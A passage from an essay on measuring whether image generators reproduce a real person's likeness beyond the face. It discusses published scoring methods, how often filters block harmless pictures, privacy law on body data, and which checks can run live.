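Developers already score some parts of a person separately, though mostly to check that a generator has copied them well. *Pro-Pose* (2025), which generates full-body portraits, adds scores for the face region alone because large areas of body and background can inflate whole-picture scores. It would be easy to do the reverse and score the body without the face. *Teleportraits* (2025) has a multimodal model compare the face and four features of the subject's appearance, mainly clothing, but not build or hair. The instructions in *OpenSubject* (2025) are broader and mention hairstyle, body shape, clothing, freckles and scars. However, the model gives only one score from 0 to 10, so a well-copied face could make up for a missing scar.

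Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What Returns*, come closest to the separation that a likeness test needs. They study video generators that have to bring back a character as they looked in an earlier scene, and score faces, torsos and backgrounds with different tools. Their main appearance score is

100 · (F_abs · F_rel · F_sep · C)^(1/4)

F_abs measures how closely the face matches the right character, and F_rel measures how much better it matches that character than the other one. F_sep checks that the two characters' faces differ, and C compares the torsos. If the clothes were a perfect copy (C = 1) but the face were a stranger's, F_abs, F_rel and F_sep would typically be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the score would be 46. Three of the four terms depend on the face, so a perfect torso can't make up for the wrong face.

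This suits Kang and colleagues' purpose, but it would not work for the singer seen from behind. Their software uses the face to decide which character a body belongs to, and it defines the torso as everything below a line just under the face, so without a face it has no torso to score. A likeness test could still adopt the team's rule for missing scores when nobody has judged a faceless picture. If one of two characters scores 70 and the software can't measure the other, the team reports a range from 35 to 85 instead of counting the missing score as zero.

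Their results also show why one combined score would be risky. One generator had the best background score because it kept generating the same room, even though its choice of place was no better than chance.

### The case against going beyond the face

A wider test may be worth the trouble even though the face is by far the strongest cue. Tu and colleagues report that, on the same set of surveillance recordings, a face model accepted 91% of same-person pairs and a body model 59%, both at a false accept rate of 0.001. This is a good reason to keep face matching as the main check on visible faces. But it doesn't help with pictures that have no visible face, which a face-only test may count as safe. The lineups would also show whether the wider test is worth the extra work. If friends recognized volunteers from the body-only pictures no more often than stand-ins, the tester could reasonably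 drop that version.

Context is not likeness, since few people would call a picture of stadium lights a picture of the singer. The test therefore includes a scene-only version and stand-ins placed in the same scene. Subtracting one recognition rate from another won't separate the cues perfectly, because a braid that barely helps viewers identify the singer in a supermarket may be decisive on a stage. So the tester should publish the rates for all five versions and leave it to courts and companies to decide which of them count as likeness.

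Over-blocking is a more serious problem. A filter that reacted to hair, build and costume could refuse pictures of tribute acts, fans in costume and women who happen to have silver braids. The benchmark by Hoag and colleagues can't measure this, because all 1,809 prompts target a known character, logo or celebrity. A generator that refused every request would get the best possible score for avoiding recognizable content. The likeness test also needs harmless prompts, such as a fan in a copy of the stage jacket, and the tester should report how many the generator refuses.

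Over-blocking is worse when the pictures a filter should block are rare. Suppose a filter catches 60% of the pictures from behind that show a real person without consent and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 1,000 of a million such pictures show someone without consent, the filter blocks 600 of them and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 97% of its blocks are mistakes. This is a reason not to search every picture for every known body, but recognizability can still be measured, since a tester can count recognitions without blocking anything. A filter can also avoid most of these mistakes by comparing a picture only with the photograph that the user uploaded. If a tribute performer uploaded her own picture, the filter would then match the result to her and would not compare it with the singer she imitates.

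A gallery of bodies and tattoos is a privacy risk. If it leaked, a stalker could use it to find people who keep their faces off the internet, and those people could not easily change their tattoos. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats physical and behavioral traits as biometric data when technical processing makes it possible to uniquely identify someone from them. It generally forbids using them for that purpose without an exception such as explicit consent. The narrower Illinois biometric privacy law covers scans of face and hand geometry but excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions and descriptions of height, weight or hair color. A body gallery might therefore have less legal protection in Illinois than a face gallery, so developers have reason to handle it more carefully.

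The evaluation needs only photographs that volunteers provide with consent and the tester can delete afterward, which makes it much safer than a permanent gallery of the public. For famous names, a tester may not need photographs, because a model that has learned someone's face tends to draw it consistently. Alper and colleagues generate four pictures from a name and check whether the faces resemble one another and differ from those generated for other names. With one older model, this measure predicted 58% of the variation in how closely the generated faces matched the real person, and with three others it predicted 33 to 44%. The method works on faces, and nobody seems to have tried it with hair or build. It also doesn't cover private people whose photographs a user uploads.

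### What can run live

A live filter has to check each picture within seconds, without help from the person's friends or a stand-in. It can search the prompt for names and use a multimodal model to try to identify anyone in the finished picture. If the user uploaded a photograph, the filter can also compare the face, body and any visible tattoo with that photograph and then delete the embeddings, so the company needs no permanent gallery. When the picture shows a person but no measurable face, the filter should record that separately rather than as "no match".

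The lineups can only run as an occasional evaluation, because the design above needs 1,000 friends and relatives, as well as volunteers willing to see themselves in generated pictures. Likelihood ratios and over-blocking rates also require many pictures whose subjects the tester already knows. Without these results, the developer would have to guess where to set the live filter's threshold for a body score.

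Strangers and machines are easier to test than friends, so a developer could test them on every new version of the generator and recruit friends only for major releases. This would be safe only if the machine results rose and fell with the friends' results, which the developer would have to check each time both were available. For example, a new generator that copied tattoos more accurately might make a woman much easier for her friends to recognize, while a body-recognition model gave the same scores as before.
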